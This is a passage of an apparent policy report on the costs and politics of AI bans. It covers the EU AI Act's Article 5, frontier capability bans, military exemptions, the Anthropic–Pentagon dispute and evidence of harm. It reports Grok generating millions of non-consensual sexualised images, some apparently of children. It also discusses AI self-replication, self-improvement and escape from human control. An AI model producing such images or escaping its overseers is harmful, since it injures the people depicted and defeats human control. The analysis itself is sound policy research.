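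Officials probably left the line out because they expected the prohibitions to cost almost nothing. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) similarly thought that the two bans on manipulation "may have little practical impact". Consumer law already prohibited much of the same conduct. The draft bans also covered only systems that were intended to distort behaviour and likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and few vendors would admit to such an intention. The two scholars thought some of the Commission's examples bordered on the fantastical, such as an inaudible sound that kept lorry drivers at the wheel for dangerously long hours.

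That reasoning doesn't cover all of today's Article 5. Legislators added the bans on inferring emotions at work and on scraping facial images later, so the 2021 assessment could not have estimated their cost. Companies did sell products that did both, but no reliable figure exists for what either kind earned in Europe. Market research firms publish forecasts for "emotion AI", but these usually include call centres, driver monitoring and medical uses, many of which remain legal. Social scoring hardly has a commercial market.

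Figures exist for a few sellers, and these are small businesses by the standards of the technology industry, although a ban could still ruin a company that depends on the banned product. Clearview AI, an American company, built its recognition database by scraping billions of photographs. A 2024 class action settlement implied that the whole company was worth about 225 million dollars, and Article 5 threatened only part of that because Clearview's main customers are American police forces. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, estimated in July 2025 that 18 "nudification" sites might together earn up to 36 million dollars a year.

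### How easily companies gave up facial recognition

Large companies have sometimes abandoned a controversial use of AI before any law required it. In March 2020, the market research firm Grand View Research predicted that the facial recognition market would grow by 14.5 per cent a year until 2027. That June, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three of the best-known suppliers pulled back within four days. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and in 2021 extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police forces until Congress passed a law governing it.

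IBM, Microsoft and Amazon gave up little facial recognition revenue. CNBC reported that the technology had brought IBM little revenue, and Microsoft said it had not been selling it to American police. The Washington Post reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early user of Amazon's system, was paying about seven dollars a month for its searches. Amazon kept selling the system to other customers.

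Meta followed in November 2021, shutting down the feature that recognised people in Facebook photographs and promising to delete more than a billion face templates. By then the feature was a liability, since Meta had agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over it. The company kept the underlying technology, and in 2024 it began testing facial recognition again to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces.

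When other companies retreated in 2020, Clearview went on selling to the police, fought regulators in several countries and kept its database, because it had no other product. The retreat is therefore weak evidence that technology companies will accept bans on AI uses in general. It shows that a company easily gives up a product that earns little and attracts trouble.

Frontier developers have behaved similarly over particular uses. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Anthropic risked a lot of money on principle, but its main business didn't depend on the contract.

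### The money behind frontier AI

Frontier AI needs data centres on a scale that few companies can finance. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was more than 210 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend the yearly income of Indicator's 18 nudification sites in less than half an hour. They expect to spend between 720 and 740 billion dollars over the whole year, including 220 billion by Amazon. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly 800 billion, which is higher because it includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

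The developers' own revenue is much smaller than this, though it is growing very fast. OpenAI said its annualised revenue was more than 20 billion dollars at the end of 2025. In February 2026 it announced an investment that valued it at 730 billion dollars, not counting the new money, or about 36 times that revenue. Anthropic announced a valuation of 380 billion dollars the same month, about 27 times its annualised revenue of 14 billion. Both companies have grown a lot since then.

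Economists disagree about how much of American growth comes from AI. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025. But the US imports many of the chips and servers, and imports don't count towards American output. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, allowed for this and concluded that AI investment had added almost nothing to growth in 2025. Without AI, some of the money, electricity and workers would have gone to other projects, so even Furman's figure doesn't mean that the economy would have stopped growing.

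The gross figure may still impress a politician more, because the spending is visible to the people who depend on it. Some of OpenAI's largest investors are also its suppliers. Amazon and Nvidia both joined the February investment, and OpenAI rents computing from Amazon and uses Nvidia's chips. A fall in the value of a frontier developer would therefore affect companies whose shares most pension funds own. Builders, power companies and makers of electrical equipment have orders that depend on future data centres. The government of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, relies on them for a large share of its taxes.

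Users also have a stake in these bans. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses, which rent computing and AI services to other firms. Those customers would notice if a ban took away a model they had built into their work, but they might hardly notice a ban on a model that nobody has trained yet.

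### What the totals leave out

How much a company would lose from a ban depends on what its data centres would earn and whether it has already built them, so the amount it invests doesn't measure the loss. Suppose a company plans a data centre that costs 10 billion dollars and expects it to earn 12 billion in today's money, after running costs. If a ban stops the project before construction, the company loses the expected profit of 2 billion but can spend the 10 billion on something else. Its suppliers lose 10 billion in sales but avoid the cost of filling the order. If the ban comes after the data centre is built, the company could lose the full 12 billion, minus whatever it can earn by using the building for permitted work.

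A later ban would put more money at stake. The four companies had already spent over 515 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, and every new data centre gives its owner more to lose from a ban on the work it was built for. Callander's argument that industries become harder to regulate as they grow applies to their spending on data centres as well as their lobbying.

The capital spending figures are also company-wide totals, so they cover far more than frontier AI, including Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud storage. Some of the AI spending goes to running existing models, which a ban on more capable models would still allow. But the figures cover only four companies, so they leave out specialist data-centre firms and everything being built elsewhere in the world.

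The totals also exclude benefits that have no price yet. If a more capable model would have found a treatment for a disease, banning the model deprives patients of that treatment, and their loss never appears in a developer's accounts. The accounts also exclude any harm the model might have done.

### Three capability bans of different breadth

The cost of a frontier capability ban depends heavily on what it forbids. Two of the examples in the Global Call for AI Red Lines are fairly narrow: bans on deploying AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction and on unauthorised self-replication and self-improvement. A ban on all models more capable than today's would be much broader.

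#### Help with weapons of mass destruction

There is no legal market for help with building a nerve agent, so a developer would lose no legitimate sales by refusing it. The developer would have to pay for safeguards, which would annoy some biologists and chemists by blocking their harmless questions. Leading developers already pay for some of these safeguards under their own safety policies.

Anthropic has published figures for one such safeguard, a set of classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. The version it described in early 2025 raised the cost of running a model by about 24 per cent and blocked an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. By January 2026 a newer version had cut the extra running cost to about 1 per cent. For a developer that spends 10 billion dollars a year on running its models, the extra cost would fall from 2.4 billion dollars a year to 100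 million. Any frontier developer could afford the newer version, and a law binding every competitor would remove the worry that a rival might save money by skipping the safeguard.

Developers that publish their models for anyone to download would lose more. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so the ban might prevent these developers from publishing their best models.

The cost rises much further if the law forbids the ability itself, even in a model that refuses to use it. According to the Red Lines campaign, OpenAI in 2025 rated the biological misuse potential of its newest models as high, while Anthropic rated its own as medium. A strict ban could therefore reach the companies' main products. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes defining weaponisation by a system's effects rather than by the computing power used to train it, which would exempt many large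 models that pose no credible threat. But the definition includes an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, whatever the developer intended, so a general-purpose model that could design a new pathogen would meet it.

A developer might avoid the losses from a capability ban by building a model that never learns the dangerous material. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training and did not noticeably damage the model's other abilities, but the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. It was also far smaller than a frontier model, which might infer some of the missing knowledge. Nobody yet knows whether a developer can cheaply remove the dangerous ability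 from a model that is excellent at biology.

#### Unauthorised self-replication and self-improvement

A ban on unauthorised replication should be cheap if it covers only what systems actually do. Customers don't pay for a model that copies itself to other computers without permission, and developers have their own reasons to prevent it, since a stolen or escaped model is a valuable asset they no longer control. Developers would pay for tighter security, monitoring and tests. The campaign's stricter wording covers systems "capable of" replicating themselves. A skilled software agent might have that ability because it is good at managing computers, which customers do pay for.

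The part about self-improvement could cost more, since developers increasingly use AI to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. The cost depends largely on what counts as human authorisation. The ban changes little if a manager can approve a month of automated research with one signature, but researchers lose some of the speed they wanted from automation if a person has to approve every significant change. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would be more expensive still if it prohibited recursive self-improvement even with human approval.

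One way to estimate the loss is to treat the ban as a delay. If automated research would bring a developer's next model forward by six months, and that model would earn an extra $10 billion a year, the ban costs the developer $5 billion. But if the law delays all its competitors equally, the industry loses less than $5 billion per developer, because some of the extra revenue would have come from customers switching between developers. A ban in one country would not reduce the loss in this way, because foreign developers could take those customers.

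#### A halt to all more capable models

A general halt would cost far more, although companies could keep selling their current models and running them on existing chips. They could also make those models cheaper and build products around them. In the first year, a halt might improve some developers' cash flow. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. A company that had to stop training better models could save much of the research and training money or use the chips for customers.

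A frontier developer's shareholders would lose heavily under a ban on more capable models, because they paid for the future models. If investors would pay ten times revenue for a company that could never release a better model, OpenAI would be worth about 200 billion dollars on its early 2026 figures, 530 billion less than its actual valuation. Ten is only a guess, and some of the 530 billion reflected hopes of selling existing models to more people, which the ban would allow. Even so, one developer's investors could plausibly lose hundreds of billions of dollars.

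Competition would probably add to the loss. If the leading developers had to stop building more capable models, others would catch up, and customers could choose from several equally good models. Prices would then fall towards the cost of running the models. Users would benefit, but the leading developers could no longer charge more for having the best models. Chip makers would also lose business, because developers would still need chips to run existing models but not to train larger ones.

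Costs on this scale can also threaten a rule after it takes effect. Gupta and Reddie describe an American rule of January 2025 that limited exports of advanced chips and AI models, using computing power as the main threshold. Within four months the new administration said it would withdraw the rule, calling it a burden on industry and harmful to diplomacy. That December it approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that rules tied to huge capital investments easily become negotiations about industrial advantage, especially when nobody has defined the harm they are meant to prevent. This case is hard to interpret, because a new administration might have dropped its predecessor's rule anyway. But a halt on frontier models would give far more companies a reason to ask the government to withdraw or loosen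 it.

### Broad bans are expensive, whichever kind they are

How much a ban costs depends mainly on its breadth, not on whether it targets a use or a capability. Meta earned about 160 billion dollars from advertising in 2024, and it relies on AI to decide who sees which advertisement. A law against using AI to target advertising would be a use ban, yet it would cost Meta far more than a requirement to stop its models from helping with nerve agents. Article 5 of the EU AI Act cost companies little because legislators banned practices that earned little and left advertising, credit scoring and recruitment legal.

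Part of the precedent argument therefore still holds. A government that has prohibited a few unprofitable uses of AI might go on to prohibit a few unprofitable capabilities at little extra cost to the industry. But the argument doesn't extend to a ban on superintelligence, which would take away the product that investors hope will justify their investments.

A narrow capability ban is hard to keep narrow, and its cost can grow quickly. A government can forbid emotion recognition in offices and leave the same software legal in hospitals, because the ban depends on where someone uses it. Abilities are harder to separate, since a model that gets better at designing medicines may also get better at designing poisons. Each of the "precursor characteristics" in the Sanders–Casar bill seems specific, but if Schlangen is right about what they cover, companies would have to withdraw products they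 are selling now.

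## What would governments give up in military power?

Governments also buy from frontier developers. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and a halt on more capable models would limit what they could buy next. European legislators didn't have to weigh such a loss when they banned certain uses of AI, because they exempted armed forces and intelligence agencies.

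### What the European exemptions cover

The first paragraph of Article 2(3) of the AI Act preserves member states' powers over national security. The second paragraph, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems that anyone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor gets the same exemption as a defence ministry. The exemption applies to the whole Act, including the prohibitions in Article 5. An army therefore appears free to use cameras to infer its recruits' emotions, which a school may not do with its pupils.

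A system sold for civilian or police work also falls outside the Act when somebody uses it for defence or national security, under Recital 24 (reproduced on the website of DATUREX, a German data protection firm). If the police use that system to investigate ordinary crime, they must follow the Act.

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's national security exemption may turn out narrower than governments wanted. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the national security exception in EU law covers only what governments do without private companies. The AI Act ignores that distinction, so the court could narrow the exemption. Data protection law also still applies when an agency relies on personal data that companies collected. A supplier that sells to both soldiers and police would need two versions of its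 product, which may not be worth the money.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. Under Article 3, a country "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence without any such condition. Vogiatzoglou finds the national security clause hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights, an older treaty that European governments still have to follow, does not exclude national security.

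These exclusions have legal as well as political causes. *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state alone. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside the organisation's work. Nobody asked governments to give up military power under Article 5, so it is no evidence of whether they would, and it provides no procedure for asking them. A frontier capability ban that covered European armed forces would need national laws or a new treaty.

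### Why a frontier capability ban can't copy the exemption

An exemption does limited damage to most use bans, because the harm happens where somebody uses the software. If a ban on scoring people's conduct exempts an intelligence agency, the foreign officials the agency scores lose their protection, but the ban still prohibits a town hall from scoring its residents.

Campaigners want to ban superintelligence mainly because they think its makers could lose control of it. That danger would be at least as great in a military laboratory as in a commercial one, and secrecy might increase it because fewer outsiders could check the work. A system that escaped human control would threaten civilians as much as soldiers, so a ban that exempted militaries would fail to protect the public.

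The exemption would also be easy for companies to use. Under wording like Article 2(3), a frontier developer could keep training larger models with the same researchers and chips, as long as the defence ministry was its only customer. The ministry would have good reason to agree because, as Vogiatzoglou notes, useful AI typically starts with commercial providers and reaches the military later. If a government closed the commercial industry but wanted to keep its military supply, it would have to pay for all the research itself.

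Some narrower exemptions could work. The armed forces could be allowed to use any model below the ceiling for any lawful purpose, and a ban on AI that helps design biological weapons could exempt a few licensed laboratories that study defences. Governments would then give up only the improvements above the ceiling.

Nobody can measure the value of those improvements precisely, but recent events suggest that officials want them badly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, to find and repair weaknesses in important software. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, had begun using it. A model that finds weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders, so its value to a government depends partly on what that government's rivals have.

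### When the benefit depends on a rival

If France bans social scoring and China does not, the ban still protects French residents, and France loses almost nothing in its competition with China. The ban is therefore worth having whatever China does.

A state that stops building more capable AI could lose a great deal if its rival carries on. Game theory has two simple models of this problem. In both, each of two states chooses either to hold (stay below an agreed ceiling on AI capability) or to race (go past it). Each cell lists State A's payoff first and State B's second. The sizes of the payoffs are invented.

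In the first model, racing alone pays best, because the winner gains a lasting military advantage.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held. A promise to hold doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking it.

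The second model changes only the payoff for racing alone, which falls from 4 to 2 because the winner also risks losing control of what it builds.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. A now prefers to hold if B holds, but still prefers to race if B races. It is therefore stable for both states to hold or for both to race, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A believes B will hold with probability p, holding is worth 3p to A on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should hold if p is more than one half.

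Cooperation gets easier as states become more afraid of losing control. If racing alone were worth only 1, A would need to put the chance that B holds at just over one third. Even a small risk can lower the payoff this way. If a controlled victory is worth 4 and a loss of control is worth minus 16, a 10 per cent chance of losing control lowers the payoff to 2. These figures leave out the harm that one state's accident would do to the other. If A thought a race between both states was worse than letting B win, it would do better to hold whatever B did, and a ban would make sense even if only one country adopted it.

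Both states have to see the danger, though. If A believes it is in the prisoner's dilemma and B believes it is in the stag hunt, A will race, and B will race too once it works out what A thinks. Persuading one government that superintelligence is dangerous may change little until the other can be persuaded too.

States in a prisoner's dilemma can also avoid racing if they play it repeatedly. Each can threaten to race forever once it catches the other racing. With the payoffs in the first table, that threat is enough if each state cares about the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But the threat works only if a state can detect cheating in time to respond. A race to superintelligence might have a last round, after which the winner need not fear retaliation.

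### Inspections and secrets

In both models a state needs to know what its rival is doing. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that getting this knowledge is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but their own government may also learn from them where to attack or how weak the other side is.

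A deal is possible only if a state can safely give its rival enough access to reassure it. Coe and Vaynman trace this problem through the arms races between the world wars, the Cold War and the inspections of Iraq after 1991. Iraq had some reason to fear the UN inspections, because American intelligence did use them to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

For frontier AI, R could be high. Satellites can find a very large data centre from its size, cooling equipment and power supply, but they can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Nuclear test bans are easier to check because seismometers in other countries can detect an explosion. AI inspectors would probably need some access to the computing work. That could expose a company's training methods or the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who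 copied the weights would have the model. Inspections could also expose the work of intelligence agencies, which may be using machines in the same building.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They expect arms control to be hardest when inspectors can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is used throughout both the armed forces and the wider economy. Frontier AI meets both conditions, since an army and a bank can rent the same model from the same company.

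Better inspection tools might lower R. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. A developer would keep a record of its training run, and inspectors would check that the record could have produced the snapshots. They could do much of the checking on computers that both sides trusted, without taking away a copy of the model. The scheme would still work only if both states accounted for nearly all their advanced chips, and a government that suspected a hidden stockpile would have no reason to believe the records.

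Article 5 raises none of these difficulties. A Spanish regulator can inspect a Spanish school without showing anything to Beijing.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration was open to some international monitoring, though. In the same week, Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to help verify the treaty banning biological weapons. His proposal would not have required the United States to give up any AI capability.

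In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The proposal included common rules but not a halt. A month later the government published a plan to spread AI through most of the Chinese economy.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. According to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026), both had rejected calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that the summit produced no binding agreement on AI. Xi wanted AI to stay "under human control", while Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

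They did agree to keep talking. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. As in the White House accord, "super intelligence" here means AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) says the dialogue covers benefits as well as risks, and the plan includes a channel for reporting incidents. The channel doesn't limit anyone's research, but it could still be useful in a stag hunt, because a government that learns about its rival's accidents may become more willing to believe that the rival is worried too.

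Official Chinese warnings about AI grew stronger in autumn 2026. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

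If China's leaders believe the essay, they may see something closer to the second table than the first. But the party gives up nothing by publishing an essay, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. China accepting a limit that constrained its own developers would be better evidence that its leaders believe the essay. The one limit that both governments have accepted, on human control of nuclear weapons, takes no capability away from either.

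#### How far behind is China?

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the combined performance of the large AI computing clusters they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared the largest individual sites. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

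Neither figure measures the gap between the models. A country can have many mid-sized data centres but no very large one, and Chinese developers have been good at getting more from fewer chips. The lead in computing is still large, though, and it affects the two governments differently.

The United States would give up more than China under a ceiling, because China could keep building until it reached the same level, ending the American lead. Americans who think that lead protects them have a reason to refuse. But the lead would also make an agreement safer for the United States. If China needed years of construction to overtake it, American intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing a violation, and American companies could restart first. Equal rivals would have less time to react. The lead is therefore a weaker argument against a deal than it first appears, though it will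 stop helping if China catches up or if training no longer requires large data centres.

### The fight over Anthropic's limits on military use

A use ban can be hard for a government to accept even though it leaves the technology alone. A few limits on military use led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts.

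Relations began well. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI would make possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

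Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might help an adversary sabotage American systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company both as a danger to the armed forces and as essential to them.

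Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Anthropic later told the court that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

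According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Yet it preferred to lose a supplier whose product Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities" rather than accept limits on those uses.

#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had denied it a proper hearing. She noted that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and that the department had conceded Claude was no riskier than similar models.

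The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the designation under the other law, from 2018. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Michael had pointed to an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the operation.

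Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority decided a supplier could be a risk under the 2018 law because of how it shaped its product, even if its intentions were good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

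Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March order was also open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, Lin's judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, while the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department's own supply chain.

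#### How much the dispute proves

The US government fought these two limits much harder than any private deployer fought Article 5. This is strong evidence that resistance depends on whether a limit binds the military, not only on whether it restricts a use or a capability. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also limit a use, but more than a decade of international talks has not produced one.

The dispute was also about who sets limits on military uses of AI. Anthropic's limits were contract terms written by a private company, and Hegseth accused it of trying to seize a veto over military operations. A ban passed by Congress would not raise that objection. It would also fit the department's preferred clause, because a use Congress prohibited would no longer be lawful. The department might well lobby against such a ban, but its treatment of Anthropic doesn't show that it would win.

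Whether the case shows how other governments would act depends partly on which court understood the government's motives. If Judge Lin is right that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, their response was harsh partly because of a dispute with one company, and another administration might have quietly changed suppliers. If the appeals court is right that the government acted because the company refused an essential contract term, other governments would probably resist similar limits.

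In either case the department had an alternative. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. A frontier capability ban would leave it without a vendor for anything above the ceiling. The appeals court's majority wrote that the department would always need new versions of its models because it could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". A halt on frontier development would force it to use such systems, and most defence ministries would tolerate that only if they believed that their rivals' systems had stopped advancing too.

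## How strong is the evidence of harm behind each ban?

Governments are more willing to give up money or military power when they can see what a technology has already done to people. Victims of fake sexual images can tell legislators what happened to them, but superintelligence has no victims because it doesn't exist yet. Use bans seem to have much stronger evidence of harm behind them, although legislators passed some with very little.

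### How victims help a ban to pass

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how "focusing events" such as earthquakes and oil spills affect American policy. These are sudden, fairly rare harms that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. They can put a neglected problem on the agenda within days. Birkland found that they are more likely to change policy when an organised group is ready to use them.

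Psychologists have also argued that one identified victim moves people more than a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave participants five dollars and invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about a hungry girl named Rokia gave 2.38 dollars on average, and those who read figures about hunger in Africa gave 1.14 dollars. However, Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2023 and found no such effect. Victims may still matter to legislators because they can testify, sue and speak to journalists, and because a politician who votes against them has to explain why.

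Documented harm also shifts the burden of proof. The people who want a ban no longer have to show that the danger is real, and the seller has to explain why the product should stay on the market.

### Wrongful arrests and false accusations of fraud

When the first EU bans took effect, the German research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch gave two examples of harm in *As of February 2025* (2025): police had jailed people after facial recognition errors, and a biased algorithm had flagged Dutch parents as fraudsters.

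The best-documented wrongful arrests happened in the United States. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his house in front of his family because facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to footage of a watch thief. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would stop arresting people based on a software match alone. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. The true number is probably higher, because police don't always tell suspects that they used the software.

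The Dutch scandal harmed far more people. Between 2005 and 2019 the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money, often tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how, from 2013, the authority chose which applications to check using a self-learning model that gave people without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The model was only part of the cause, because officials also decided to treat small mistakes as fraud and read the law as requiring parents to repay everything.

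Neither case led to a ban that would have prevented it. Article 5 restricts live facial recognition, but police identified Williams from recorded footage, which AlgorithmWatch points out the Act doesn't ban. The Act classes software that decides who gets public benefits as high-risk but doesn't ban it. Article 5's ban on social scoring might cover some versions of the Dutch model, but it wasn't written to stop checks for benefit fraud.

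The ban on scraping facial images is more closely connected to a known victim. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for nearly a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. A sheriff's office there had used Clearview AI, whose database comes from scraped photographs, to identify him.

Legislators therefore had good evidence that AI was hurting people, but they often imposed duties instead of banning the practice. Police and tax authorities wanted to keep these tools, and documented harm was not enough to get them banned.

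### Grok and the ban on "nudification"

Harm from sexualised images led directly to a ban. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times used a different method and estimated at least 1.8 million in nine days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted the feature in January.

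The scandal was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and European legislators already had a bill they could use. The Commission had proposed its simplification of the AI Act on 19 November 2025, about a month before the scandal, without any ban on such tools. On 7 May 2026, Parliament and the member states agreed to add one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. Members were voting on the whole package, including the delays for high-risk systems, so the totals don't show how many had doubts about the ban itself.

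According to the law firm Cooley, the final text was adopted on 29 June and entered into force on 27 July. The ban applied from 2 December, less than a year after the scandal began, and did not exempt systems already on the market.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text of the ban on intimate material, which covers only realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Providers may not sell a tool intended to make such material, and they must build safeguards into systems that foreseeably produce it. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make the material.

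To justify its ban, the European Union describes non-consensual intimate images in the recitals as sexual violence, mainly against women, that can cause lasting psychological damage, and it cites the spread of nudification apps as an urgent reason to act. It also argues that the ban is a proportionate limit on free expression and business. Evidence of harm helps the legal case for the ban as well as the political one, because a court is more likely to accept a restriction that solves a known problem.

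The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted Grok images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, but the ban's recitals exclude partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts. Many of the Grok images might therefore be outside Article 5, though they may break other laws.

### Bans that came before the evidence

The EU had much less evidence for two of its original bans, those on social scoring and subliminal manipulation.

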